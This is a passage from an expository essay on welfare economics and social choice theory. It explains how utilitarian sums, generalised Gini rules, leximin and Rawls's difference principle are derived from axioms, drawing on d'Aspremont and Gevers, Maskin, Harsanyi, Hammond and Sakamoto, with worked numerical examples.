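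If g is always zero, the official ranks options by the mean, which gives the same ranking as the sum when the group is fixed. Otherwise g can be a penalty for inequality. Hall and colleagues give two examples, which are stated in terms of costs but translate easily into utilities.

One mixes the sum and maximin. It takes the mean and adds γ times the worst-off person's deviation from it, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The scores are 6 − 5γ for X, 5 − γ for Y and about 5.67 − 2.67γ for Z. X is best when γ is below 1/7, Z is best between 1/7 and 2/5, and Y is best above 2/5.

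The other example multiplies the mean by 1 − γG, where G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality based on the gaps between all pairs of people. X is best when γ is below 3/8, and Z is best when γ is from 3/8 to 1. Y is never best, although it is the most equal option, because the rule depends on gaps throughout the group and gives the worst-off person less weight than maximin does.

The penalty must also be limited, because a large enough one would violate the Pareto condition. Hall and colleagues point out that the Gini index on its own ranks costs of 3 for each of two people above costs of 1 and 2, even though both costs are higher.

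Both examples are *rank-weighted* rules. They sort each utility vector from lowest to highest, multiply each utility by a weight for its position, and add the results. With γ = 1 and three people, the Gini rule gives the worst-off person a weight of 5, the middle person 3 and the best-off person 1, so X scores 38, Y 41 and Z 43. Equal weights give the sum, and putting all the weight on the lowest position gives maximin. Rules whose weights never increase from the lowest position to the highest form the *generalised Gini* family.

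Under these rules, the utility of someone unaffected by a choice can change which option is better, because it helps determine which weights apply to the others. Suppose two people can have either (4, 8) or (5, 6), and a third person's utility is the same either way. The weights are 5, 3 and 1, from worst off to best off. If the third person has 0, the totals are 20 and 21, so the second option is better. If the third person has 10, the totals are 54 and 53, so the first is better.

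Whether this is a fault depends on what the official cares about. If she cares about inequality across the whole group, a bystander's position can be relevant, but she then needs to know about everyone, including people with nothing at stake. Under a weaker condition, unaffected people must not influence a choice as long as everyone keeps the same place in the order. D'Aspremont and Gevers report that this condition leads to rank-weighted rules, given full comparability, strong Pareto, anonymity and continuity. Adding the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours transfers from better-off to worse-off people that narrow the gap between them, restricts the result to the generalised Gini family.

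The Gini rule also needs somewhat more information than separate comparisons of levels and gains. Suppose Ann and Ben can have (10, 55) or (30, 20), and the worse-off person counts double. The scores are 75 and 70, so the first option wins. Adding 9 to both of Ben's utilities gives (10, 64) and (30, 29). Ann still gains 20 from the second option, Ben still loses 35, and the order of the four utilities is the same. But the scores are now 84 and 88, so the second option wins, because the gaps between Ann's and Ben's utilities have changed. d'Aspremont and Gevers report that if the official cannot measure those gaps, the sum of utilities is the only rule she can use that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and continuity.

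For groups of three or more, full comparability permits rules other than rank-weighted ones. Suppose we also require convexity, which means that averaging two utility vectors never produces one worse than both. The official must then pick a set of possible weightings of the people, calculate each option's average utility under every weighting in the set, and judge the option by its lowest average. If the set contains only the equal weighting, this ranks options by total utility. If it contains every possible weighting, the rule is maximin, because the lowest average comes from putting all the weight on whoever is worst off.

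Even so, full comparability restricts how the official can respond to inequality. In Roberts's example, she judges (10, 10) and (8, 14) to be equally good, so she accepts an increase of 1 in the mean as compensation for a gap of 6. Her ranking must stay the same when the utility scale changes, so she must also judge (9, 12) and (6, 18) to be just as good as (10, 10). The increase in the mean that compensates for a gap is therefore proportional to the gap, such as 2 for a gap of 12, and she cannot object more strongly to each further unit of inequality as the gap widens.

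She must also judge (1,010, 1,010) and (1,008, 1,014) equally good. Adding 1,000 to everyone's utilities changes no comparison of levels or gains, so she must treat a gap of 6 between two destitute people like a gap of 6 between two people who have everything they need. Both commitments depend on her being free to move the common zero. If zero has a fixed meaning, such as a level of welfare that is neither good nor bad, she may only multiply everyone's utilities by the same number. Her judgement about (10, 10) and (8, 14) then commits her to ranking (20, 20) and (16, 28) equally, but no longer settles how (10, 10) compares with (9, 12).

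## Comparing gains: the case for adding utilities

Moving from X to Z gives person 1 a gain of 2 and person 3 a loss of 2. Suppose the official knows that this gain and this loss are equally large, and can make the same kind of comparison for any two people, but doesn't know who is worse off than whom. In 1977 d’Aspremont and Gevers proved that, with only this information, she has to rank the options by the sum of utilities if she accepts independence, strong Pareto and anonymity.

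The invariance condition here is unit comparability, which gives everyone the same unit but leaves each person's zero arbitrary. Adding utilities satisfies this condition, but showing that no other rule does is harder. The proof adapts John Milnor's 1954 proof about decisions under uncertainty and uses little more than subtraction and sorting.

### Proof by subtraction

The vectors (1, 8) and (4, 5) both add up to 9. The official may shift each person's scale, so she subtracts each person's smaller entry from both vectors, taking 1 from the first person's entries and 5 from the second's. This leaves (0, 3) and (3, 0). Anonymity makes these equally good, since they differ only in who has the 3. The shifts cannot have changed the ranking, so (1, 8) and (4, 5) are equally good too.

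With more people, she may need several rounds, sorting each vector between rounds, which anonymity allows. To compare X = (1, 8, 9) with Y = (4, 5, 6), she first adds 1 to each of Y's utilities. This gives (5, 6, 7), which has the same total as X.

| Step | From X | From Y with 1 added for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 8, 9) | (5, 6, 7) |
| Subtract the smaller entry in each position | (0, 2, 2) | (4, 0, 0) |
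| Sort | (0, 2, 2) | (0, 0, 4) |
| Subtract again | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Sort | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |

The vectors are now identical, so X is exactly as good as (5, 6, 7). That vector is better than Y for everybody, so X is better than Y.

Without anonymity, the official can give people different weights. She can shift each person's utility scale until one of the two vectors she is comparing is all zeros, so only the differences between the vectors can matter. Suppose a change that gives Ann 2 and takes 1 from Ben makes things neither better nor worse. Repeating the change must also be neutral, so a gain of 4 for Ann offsets a loss of 2 for Ben, and larger changes offset each other at the same rate. In their later survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers show that with continuity and strong Pareto the result is always a weighted sum with positive weights, and that adding anonymity makes the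 weights equal.

### Ignoring who is worse off

Critics of utilitarianism object that (1, 8) and (4, 5) should not tie, because the second is more equal. The theorem gives them no reason to change their minds because, as d'Aspremont and Gevers say, the invariance condition already contains the indifference to distribution. Suppose the official prefers (4, 5) because it helps the worse-off person. The condition lets her add 10 to person 1's utility in both options, so the choice becomes one between (11, 8) and (14, 5). The same change now takes from the worse-off person to help the better-off one. Her evidence fits both descriptions equally well, so she cannot favour the change on grounds of equality.

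If she really cannot tell who is worse off, this is reasonable advice about acting in ignorance. But such ignorance would be odd, because someone who can tell that Ann's gain is as large as Ben's loss will usually have some idea which of them has the worse life. The 1977 paper concludes that, once comparisons between people are allowed, full comparability is the "only natural form of invariance". If the official knows the levels but sets them aside, unit comparability is a moral judgement, and the critics dispute that judgement.

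The survey also describes a theorem that does not require an invariance condition. It combines strong Pareto with an axiom that any transfer of utility between two people, in either direction, leaves the outcome equally good. d'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that many readers will find this axiom attractive as a principle of equity, and the axiom comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion.

Adding utilities can still favour an equal distribution of income, as Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) point out in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*. Suppose the official has £100 to divide between Ann and Ben, and each person's utility is the square root of his or her income. An equal split produces a total of about 14.1, and giving everything to one of them produces 10. But this argument for equal incomes works only if they benefit equally from money. If an illness halves the utility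 Ben gets from any income, the sum is highest when he receives £20 and Ann £80, although he would be worse off than her even with equal shares.

### Maskin's theorem

In *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (1978), Eric Maskin derived the rule of adding utilities for an official who can compare levels as well as gains. He thought it "somewhat arbitrary" to assume that she can compare only gains. His theorem keeps independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, and adds continuity and *separability*, which means that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on people whose utility is the same under both.

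The proof narrows down the possible rules in four steps:

1. Continuity and Pareto ensure that some continuous formula reproduces the ranking.
2. By a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, separability lets the formula take the form of a sum, g₁(u₁) + g₂(u₂) + …, with one function for each person. Rank-weighted rules such as the Gini rule drop out here, because they let bystanders influence the choice.
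3. Anonymity makes all these functions the same function g.
4. Full comparability forces the graph of g to be a straight line, which leaves the plain sum.

The last step is surprising because adding square roots of utilities would also satisfy the first three, and would favour the worse off. Suppose the official does favour them, and judges that two people with 0.4 each are as well off together as two people with 0 and 1. Changing the common zero and unit must not affect this judgement. So for any two levels, it must be just as good for both people to have the level 40 per cent of the way from the lower to the higher.

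Now let g be 0 at utility 0 and 1 at utility 1. Then g must be 1/2 at 0.4, which is 40 per cent of the way from 0 to 1. By the same reasoning, it is 1/4 at 0.16 and 3/4 at 0.64. But 40 per cent of the way from 0.16 to 0.64 is 0.352, so g must be 1/2 there as well. This is impossible because g must rise with utility, so it cannot have the same value at 0.352 and 0.4. The same contradiction occurs for every percentage except 50.

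Maskin's argument for the sum is better than one from ignorance, but it moves the disagreement to other conditions. Egalitarians who care about gaps across the whole group will reject separability. Without continuity, leximin also meets the remaining conditions. Full comparability lets the official move the common zero, an assumption Maskin concedes may be too strong. He cites Sen's suggestion that there could be a "distinguished point of utilities below which misery dominates". If there is such a point, the official can't move the zero freely, and the argument against adding square roots of utilities fails.

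### Harsanyi's theorem

The classical utilitarians said very little about why one should add utilities rather than combine them in some other way. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for adding them. The better known of these, from his *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), starts from choices between gambles.

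Its premises, as Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states them, are these:

- For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person satisfies expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking of gambles satisfies it too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

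A ranking of gambles satisfies expected utility theory if we can assign numbers to outcomes so that a better gamble always has a higher probability-weighted average. Economists call these numbers *von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities*, after the theory's developers. The theory's main axiom is that mixing the same chance of some third outcome into two gambles does not change which is better.

Suppose the official assigns a value of 10 to each of the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and would like to value a guaranteed (0.5, 0.5) more highly because it is equal. A coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives Ann and Ben an expected utility of 0.5 each, the same as the guaranteed outcome. Both are therefore indifferent between the two, so by the third premise the two are equally good overall. But the official follows expected utility theory, so the coin toss is worth 10, the average value of its two possible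 outcomes. The equal outcome must therefore be worth 10 as well.

The value of an average of utility vectors has to equal the average of their values. Only a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, has this property.

D'Aspremont and Gevers show that the mixing axiom, applied to a welfare ordering, implies the invariance condition behind the 1977 theorem. Mixing (1, 8) and (4, 5) half and half with (20, 0) produces (10.5, 4) and (12, 2.5). The official must rank the new pair as she ranked the old one, although person 1 is worse off than person 2 in both of the old options and better off in both of the new ones. Harsanyi therefore gives her a reason to disregard utility levels even when she knows them, which the argument from ignorance does not provide.

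The theorem assumes that everybody agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that it does not extend to cases where people have their own beliefs. Suppose Ann is 90 per cent sure that it will rain and Ben is 90 per cent sure that it will not. They consider a bet in which Ann gains 1 unit of utility and Ben loses 2 if it rains, and Ben gains 1 and Ann loses 2 if it stays dry. Each expects to gain 0.7, so both want the bet. But their total utility falls by 1 whatever the weather, so an official who adds utilities in each case will reject it.

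### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's premises leave no room for fair chances. The survey by d’Aspremont and Gevers presents a later version of his example, with two people who are alike in every relevant way and an official who can toss a fair coin.

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the benefit | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| The coin decides who gets it | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
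| The coin decides whether both get it | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The expected total is 1 in each case, so with equal weights Harsanyi's official is indifferent between the three plans. Diamond thought the second was better than the first because it gives Ben a chance. His view conflicts with applying expected utility theory to the official's preferences, because if she regards (1, 0) and (0, 1) as equally good, a coin toss between them cannot be better than either.

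Many people also prefer the third plan to the second because it never leaves one person better off than the other. This preference conflicts with the Pareto premise instead, since both plans give each person an even chance of the benefit.

Suppose the official uses maximin. If she applies it to each side of the coin and then averages, the plans score 0, 0 and 1/2. If she works out each person's expected utility first and then applies maximin, they score 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Averaging the two scores gives 0, 1/4 and 1/2, which is the full order that many people find intuitive and that neither method produces alone. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggested such averaging in 1997. In 1992, Epstein and Segal had proposed keeping the Pareto premise and giving up expected utility for the official. In their theory, when two gambles are equally good overall but two people disagree about which is better, tossing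 a coin between them is better than either gamble.

Harsanyi replied that people should treat risk the same way when judging impartially as they do in ordinary life. Someone with an equal chance of being Ann or Ben would have an even chance of the benefit under either of the first two plans, and so would have no reason to prefer the coin. Diamond's supporters can answer that fairness to Ben differs from prudence by someone who might turn out to be Ben.

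They face a more awkward problem after the toss. If the coin lands heads, the official is about to give the benefit to Ann, and tossing again would once more give Ben a chance. To avoid tossing forever, she has to say that Ben has already had his chance. This is sensible, but it makes her ranking depend on what might have happened as well as on what can still happen. Defenders of Harsanyi could also treat being denied a chance as a harm to Ben and lower his utility under the first plan. The example then no longer contradicts the theorem, but the official has to decide what is fair before she can assign the utilities.

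This dispute matters even for choices that involve no risk. If a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) can be better than either outcome, the toss no longer determines the value of a certain (0.5, 0.5), and the official may favour equality after all.

### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recall that Harsanyi's theorems were "first acclaimed as pathbreaking", and that Sen later criticised them as hardly relevant to social ethics. His objection, which John Weymark developed, is that the theorems add up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities without showing that these measure how well off people are.

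Suppose an even chance of welfare 1 or welfare 9 is exactly as good for Ann as a guaranteed 4. Her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities could then be the square roots of her welfare, because 2 is halfway between 1 and 3. If the same is true of Ben and both have equal weight, the theorem implies that the official should add the square roots. She will rank welfare levels of 4 and 5 above levels of 1 and 9, because the square roots sum to about 4.24 in the first case and 4 in the second. This gives priority to the worse off. A utilitarian would choose levels of 1 and 9, because total welfare is then 10 rather than 9.

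Harsanyi replied that the official still represents people's interests by their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and adds them up. He called the refusal to describe these utilities as welfare a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen answered that we can judge the size of welfare gains by introspection, without thinking about gambles.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether there was ever a definite quantity for him to get wrong, and calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup". Although it may be clear that Ann is better off with B than with A, and better off still with C, it is much less clear what makes the step from A to B twice as large as the step from B to C. Greaves argues that the early utilitarians' use of "well-being" did not settle this, and that Harsanyi was entitled to settle it by using gambles.

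This answers the charge that Harsanyi changed the subject, but it also makes his conclusion less informative. If no fact determines whether Ann's levels are 1, 4 and 9 or 1, 2 and 3, then adding welfare and giving priority to the worse off can be two descriptions of one ranking. An official who measures welfare another way, such as with a survey or a health index, cannot use the theorem to justify adding her numbers until she shows that they match how good various gambles are for people.

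Greaves accepts the separate criticism about the weights. The theorem cannot establish that everyone counts equally, because the unit of each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities is arbitrary. Anonymity can establish it only if the official already has a common unit for people's utilities.

### Dominance in place of expected utility

Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023), assume expected utility theory neither for individuals nor for the official. For a fixed group of at least three people, they rely mainly on two weaker conditions:

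- *Social statewise dominance*: if one gamble's outcome is at least as good overall as another's however the coin lands, the first gamble is at least as good. If it is also better in some case, the gamble is better.
- *Individual stochastic dominance*: if one gamble gives everyone at least as high a chance as another of exceeding each level of utility, it is at least as good. If it gives someone a higher chance of exceeding some level, it is better.

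They also assume continuity, a complete ranking of riskless outcomes, and compensation, which means that a change in one person's utility can always make up for changes in the others' utilities.

Separability, which Maskin had to assume, now follows from the two dominance conditions. The Gini rule illustrates the connection. In the earlier example, it violated separability by ranking (5, 6) above (4, 8) when a third person had utility 0, but below it when that person had utility 10.

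| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | (5, 6, 0) | (5, 6, 10) |
| Second | (4, 8, 0) | (5, 6, 10) |
| Third | (5, 6, 0) | (4, 8, 10) |

The first gamble is better than the second because it is better on heads and the same on tails. The third is better than the first because it is the same on heads and better on tails, so it must also be better than the second. But the second and third gambles give each person the same chances: an even chance of 4 or 5 for the first person, of 6 or 8 for the second, and of 0 or 10 for the third. Individual stochastic dominance therefore requires ranking these two gambles equally, which rules out the Gini rule.

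We can show that the official follows expected utility by moving utility between people and between outcomes. Suppose she adds plain utilities when there is no risk, and that a fair coin gives Ann and Ben (1, 8) on heads and (4, 5) on tails. She can replace these with (9, 0) and (0, 9), which have the same totals. Moving Ben's 9 from tails to heads leaves his chance of getting it unchanged, so (9, 9) on heads and (0, 0) on tails is just as good, and so is (18, 0) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. She can do the same with any other gamble, and then compare the two by a single number, Ann's utility on heads.

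The conclusion is weaker than Harsanyi's in one respect, because the official must add up some increasing function of each person's utility, but not necessarily the utility itself. For example, she may add the square roots of utilities, which favours the worse off. Sen and Weymark's objection then has much less force, because the theorem is not meant to show that she should add welfare.

The weaker condition helps Diamond's supporters less. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, then the first two coin-toss plans have equally good outcomes on heads and on tails, so they tie under social statewise dominance. Anyone who prefers the coin has to reject this condition as well as the stronger theory that Harsanyi assumed.

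Individual stochastic dominance also makes the second and third plans tie, which Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge is controversial. They therefore prove another theorem, for populations whose size can vary, with a weaker condition. It covers only people who are certain to exist, and it lets the official swap outcomes between heads and tails only if she does so for all of them at once. She can no longer swap Ben's outcomes without also swapping Ann's, so no single axiom forces the second and third plans to tie. The axioms together still force the tie, however, so someone who is confident that the third plan is better will conclude that at least one axiom is false.

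## Comparing levels: maximin and leximin

To add utilities, the official has to know how large people's gains and losses are. Suppose she can compare only levels, so she can tell that person 1 is worse off under Y than person 2 is under X, but not by how much. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, discusses one source of such knowledge, which Arrow called "extended sympathy". Someone imagines being each person under each option and ranks these positions from best to worst. With three people and three options, this ranks nine positions but doesn't measure the distances between them. The ranking reflects one person's point of view, so the official needs a further reason to think that others would agree with it.

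A planner who can compare only utility levels can still use maximin, but it violates strong Pareto because it ignores everyone except the worst-off. For example, it ranks the utilities (4, 4, 4) and (4, 90, 90) equally.

*Leximin*, which Sen named, fixes this. The official sorts both vectors from lowest to highest and compares the lowest entries. If they are equal, she compares the second lowest, and so on until she finds a difference. So (4, 90, 90) wins on the second-lowest entry. If one option is better for someone and worse for nobody, its sorted vector is higher at some place and lower at none, so leximin satisfies strong Pareto.

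Leximin also satisfies separability, unlike maximin. Suppose two people can have either (4, 8) or (5, 6). Maximin ranks the options equally if a third person has 0 either way, but favours (5, 6) if the third person has 10 either way. Leximin favours (5, 6) in both cases, because inserting the same number into two sorted lists does not change which list is higher where they first differ.

### Hammond's equity axiom

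In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond captured this priority for the worse off in an axiom about two people. Suppose Ann is worse off than Ben under both of two options, one option is better for Ann and the other is better for Ben, and nobody else is affected. *Hammond equity* requires Ann's better option to be at least as good overall. So (2, 9) must be at least as good as (1, 10), and (2, 3) at least as good as (1, 1,000).

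The Pigou–Dalton principle also favours Ann, but only when she gains as much as Ben loses. Hammond's axiom sets no limit on how much Ben may lose for each unit Ann gains. d'Aspremont and Gevers call this controversial, even though the axiom implies only that the new distribution is at least as good as the old one. Together with strong Pareto, it can imply that the new distribution is better. By Hammond equity, (1.5, 3) is at least as good as (1, 1,000). By strong Pareto, (2, 3) is better than (1.5, 3), because Ann is better off and Ben is no worse off, so (2, 3) is also better than (1, 1,000).

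Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, shows that a commitment about two-person conflicts spreads to conflicts of every size. Suppose the official has to choose between (1, 100, 100) and (2, 3, 3), where two people would each lose 97 so that Ann can gain 1. She can get from the first vector to the second in three steps:

1. Ann rises from 1 to 1.4 and Ben falls from 100 to 2.5, which gives (1.4, 2.5, 100).
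2. Ann rises to 1.8 and the third person, Cara, falls from 100 to 2.5, which gives (1.8, 2.5, 2.5).
3. Everyone rises, to (2, 3, 3).

The first two steps are improvements by the strict version of Hammond equity, and the third is an improvement by strong Pareto. Each loser uses up only part of Ann's gain, so the method also works with a million losers. Similar steps show that strong Pareto, anonymity and Hammond equity together imply the leximin ranking of every pair of utility vectors. The argument doesn't depend on which comparisons between people are meaningful, so even an official who can measure gains and losses precisely must reach the same conclusion if she accepts these axioms.

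She might try to limit the priority to people who are seriously deprived, say those with less than half the mean utility. d'Aspremont and Gevers report a theorem by Bertil Tungodden (1999) showing that this compromise fails. Suppose the choice is between (8, 10) and (8.5, 9), where nobody is deprived. Both people would prefer (8.2, 1,000) to (8, 10). But in (8.2, 1,000) the first person is far below half the mean, so raising that person from 8.2 to 8.5 takes priority, whatever the second person loses. That makes (8.5, 9) at least as good as (8.2, 1,000), and therefore better than (8, 10). The worse-off person thus gets priority even when nobody is deprived. The argument works because making one person very rich raises the mean. In larger groups this doesn't change the median, and Tungodden's theorem fails if the median replaces the mean.

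### One conflict settles the rest

All this assumes that the worse-off person should prevail. In their 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers come close to deriving this assumption from the official's ignorance. They assume independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and level comparability, which allows her to apply any increasing function to utilities, provided it is the same for everyone.

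Suppose she prefers (2, 9) to (1, 10). A common stretching of the scale can turn the levels 1, 2, 9 and 10 into any other four in the same order, so her preference in this conflict determines her preference in every conflict of this kind. For example, the levels could become 1, 2, 3 and 1,000, so she must also prefer (2, 3) to (1, 1,000). If she instead prefers (1, 10) to (2, 9), she must also prefer (1, 10) to (8, 9), even though this gives Ben only one more unit and Ann seven fewer.

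She cannot call them all ties. If (1, 10) tied with (2, 9), it would also tie with (1.5, 9), because the four levels are in the same order. Then (1.5, 9) would tie with (2, 9), even though (2, 9) is better for Ann and the same for Ben.

Separability allows the official to change the level of a bystander, Cara, freely, as long as it is the same under both options. A stretching moves her level along with the others, so if she is between Ann and Ben, it cannot turn their conflict into one where she is below both. Without separability, the official could compare the middle person first, then the lowest, then the highest. This rule favours the better-off person in a conflict between the lowest and the middle, but the worse-off person in a conflict between the middle and the highest.

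That leaves leximin, under which the worse-off person always prevails, and *leximax*, under which the better-off person does. Leximax compares the highest utilities first and works down. D'Aspremont and Gevers exclude it with a "minimal equity" axiom, which in their 1977 paper states that the rule is not leximax. In their later survey, the axiom requires only one conflict in which the option that is better for the worse-off person is at least as good as the other. Sen's *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* derives leximin in a closely related way.

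Adding utilities also satisfies separability and minimal equity, so d'Aspremont and Gevers can present their theorems on leximin and on the sum as differing only in the invariance condition. An official who accepts these principles adds utilities if she can compare only gains, and uses leximin if she can compare only levels. D'Aspremont and Gevers consider the argument that leximin takes less effort to apply because levels are easier to find out, but they dismiss this advantage as illusory once comparisons between people are possible at all.

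The result here depends mostly on the invariance condition, as it did for the sum, because an official who cannot tell a loss of 997 from a loss of 1 must treat the two losses alike.

Avoiding this result takes a good deal of information. Suppose an observer can rank all the gaps between utility levels by size but cannot say how much larger one gap is than another. By her current numbers, (1, 2, 8.5) has a total of 11.5, and (4, 4, 4) has 12. Replacing 8.5 with 9.6 keeps all the gaps in the same order but raises the first total to 12.6, above the second. Her information therefore doesn't determine which total is larger, and the survey by d’Aspremont and Gevers shows that, given the other conditions, leximin is again the only rule left.

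### What continuity permits

Leximin is not continuous. It ranks (1.01, 2) and (1.0001, 2) above (1, 3), but it ranks (1, 2) below (1, 3). Sakamoto (2020), in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*, uses these vectors to show that no rule satisfies Hammond equity, strong Pareto and continuity together. This matters in practice because a measurement error in the fourth decimal place of the worst-off person's utility can reverse a decision that affects everyone else's welfare.

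The official can keep continuity if she weakens strong Pareto to require only that an option better for everybody is better overall. With anonymity and level comparability, she then has to pick one position, such as the lowest or second lowest, and rank options by the utility of whoever occupies it.

The proof uses the equal level *e* from Roberts's argument, where everyone having *e* would be as good as the actual vector. Suppose that *e* is 8.5 for X = (1, 8, 9). The scale can be stretched so that 1, 8 and 9 stay where they are and 8.5 moves to 8.7. Everyone having 8.5 and everyone having 8.7 would then both be as good as X, which is impossible because the second is better for everybody. So *e* must be one of X's own levels, 1, 8 or 9. Stretching can also turn these into any other three distinct levels in the same order, so *e* is always the level at the same position in the order, and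 continuity extends this to vectors with ties.

The official chooses Y if the lowest position decides, which is the maximin rule, and X if the middle or highest position decides. Of these positional rules, only maximin satisfies Hammond equity. The middle rule, for example, violates it by ranking (1, 5, 9) above (2, 4, 9). Maximin is also a limiting case of the generalised means, which otherwise depend on more than one position.

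### When levels and gains are both comparable

An official with full comparability can weigh Ann's gain against Ben's loss, and might want to count Ann's gain somewhat more because she is worse off. In 1978 Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved that separability almost entirely rules this out. For three or more people, the only rules that also satisfy strong Pareto and anonymity are leximin, leximax and weakly utilitarian rules, which always favour the higher total but may break ties by another criterion.

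The original proof is long, and d'Aspremont and Gevers do not sketch it. Sakamoto found a much shorter one. Suppose Ann's utility is 0, Ben's is 1, and nobody else is affected. There is a threshold *t* such that giving both of them the same level is an improvement if that level is above *t* and makes things worse if it is below *t*. Full comparability implies that the threshold lies at the same fraction of the distance between any two levels, and separability implies that this fraction is the same for any two people, whatever the others' utilities are.

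If *t* is 0, the official will take almost everything from Ben to raise Ann slightly, and the rule is leximin. If *t* is 1, it is leximax. For any value in between, the worse-off person counts (1 − *t*)/*t* times as much as the better-off one, which is 1.5 times if *t* is 0.4. In a group of three, the lowest person would then count 1.5 times as much as the middle one, who would count 1.5 times as much as the highest. The lowest would therefore count 2.25 times as much as the highest. But applying the threshold directly to the lowest and the highest gives 1.5. The two figures agree only if *t* is 1/2, which means everyone counts equally.

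This theorem uses Maskin's conditions except continuity, which ruled out every rule but the sum. Adding Hammond equity instead of continuity leaves only leximin. Anyone who accepts the other conditions must therefore give the worse off either absolute priority or none, except to break ties between equal sums, such as by choosing (4, 5) over (1, 8).

Sakamoto thinks separability is the least defensible of the conditions and replaces it with the weaker one used for the rank-weighted rules, under which bystanders have no influence as long as everyone keeps the same place in the order. The threshold can then differ between pairs of neighbouring positions, and the Pigou–Dalton principle keeps each threshold between 0 and 1/2. Sakamoto calls the resulting family *generalised leximin*. The official divides the positions into blocks from the bottom up, compares the weighted sums of the lowest block,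 and moves to the next block only if they tie. This is leximin if every position is its own block, and a generalised Gini rule, possibly with extra tie-breaking rules, if there is a single block.

The rules in between can favour an option that is worse for the worst-off person. If the two lowest positions form one block with equal weights, X and Y both score 9 and Z scores 10, so Z comes first. The official then decides between X and Y by looking at the best-off person. This favours X, even though its worst-off person has the lowest utility in any of the three options. Sakamoto acknowledges that ties within a block can also go against the worse off, and that ruling this out requires a stronger equity axiom.

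### Rawls's difference principle

Economists often call maximin and leximin "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls and his book *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but his own *difference principle* differs from both. According to *Two Interpretations of the Difference Principle*, his theory requires that social and economic inequalities be attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and that they improve, ideally maximise, the life situation of the least advantaged group. A separate principle of equal liberty takes precedence over both requirements.

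Rawls applies the difference principle to a society's basic institutions, such as its system of property and taxation, not to individual decisions. He measures advantage by "primary goods", which d'Aspremont lists as "rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth". A rich and powerful man who is miserable may have the lowest utility in the country without belonging to Rawls's least advantaged group. Rawls holds people responsible for their own aims, so the state is not responsible for compensating the man for his misery. Rawls does not need the utilities or the unrestricted domain that the theorems about leximin assume.

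Rawls imagines people agreeing on principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or aims. They have no basis for estimating their chance of ending up in any particular position, and they will have to live with the result permanently. He argues that they would secure the best possible minimum rather than gamble with it.

Rawls's maximin criterion of equity resembles the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty, which tells a person to pick the act with the best worst outcome. But in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insists that the two are "two very different things", and gives reasons for the criterion that do not rely on the rule. One is that people should agree only to principles they could honour whatever position they turned out to have. A utilitarian society may ask the worst off to accept even less because others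 gain more. Under the difference principle, the better off gain only in ways that also help the worst off, and Rawls thinks both groups could accept this.

### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, attacks maximin both as a rule for individual choice and as a criterion of equity. He argues that someone in New York who followed maximin would have to turn down a much better job in Chicago because the flight there might crash. The worst outcome of accepting is death, and maximin takes no account of how unlikely it is.

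Harsanyi objects that maximin leads to "absurd" decisions when the worst-off person has little to gain. Suppose a society has met everyone's material needs and has some resources left. It can pay either for a gifted person to study higher mathematics, which would bring her great satisfaction, or for training that might teach a severely disabled person to tie his shoelaces. If the disabled person is worse off either way, maximin requires the training, however small his benefit and however large her loss.

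Rawls replied that he did not intend the criterion for small-scale cases, such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi found it strange that basic moral principles should depend on the number of people involved, though he accepted maximin as a useful approximation in some areas, such as the theory of taxation. Rawls's position is easier to defend than Harsanyi's objection suggests, because Rawls distinguishes institutions from individual decisions, and the difference in numbers is only a consequence of that distinction. A tax system shapes people's whole lives and they can hardly leave it, so there is a reason to justify it to those who do worst under it.

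Rawls also denied that the extreme cases would arise. He thought that where people have equal liberties and open careers, institutions that greatly improve the prospects of the better off will usually do something for the worst off too, so the official would not have to choose between a penny for one group and a fortune for everyone else. This may be a fair reply for Rawls, but it does not help someone who defends leximin by the theorems, because the proofs require an unrestricted domain and so rely on such cases.

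A defender of the theorems could answer instead that if only levels are comparable, no fact makes one gain trivial and another large. But most people are confident that learning to tie one's shoelaces is a smaller gain than a fulfilling career. If they are right, the official ignores information she has when she compares only levels.

Harsanyi proposes that people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise their expected utility, which leads them to choose the highest average. *The Harsanyi-Rawls debate*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accordingly treats the dispute as one about how to decide when the odds are unknown, with Harsanyi following Laplace's principle of treating the possibilities as equally likely and Rawls following Abraham Wald's maximin. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, considers this a mistake. On his reading, Rawls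 withholds probabilities to express ideals of autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality. If he is right, the example of the flight to Chicago has little bearing on the difference principle. His point does not affect the shoelaces example, which concerns how to treat two people and does not use the veil.

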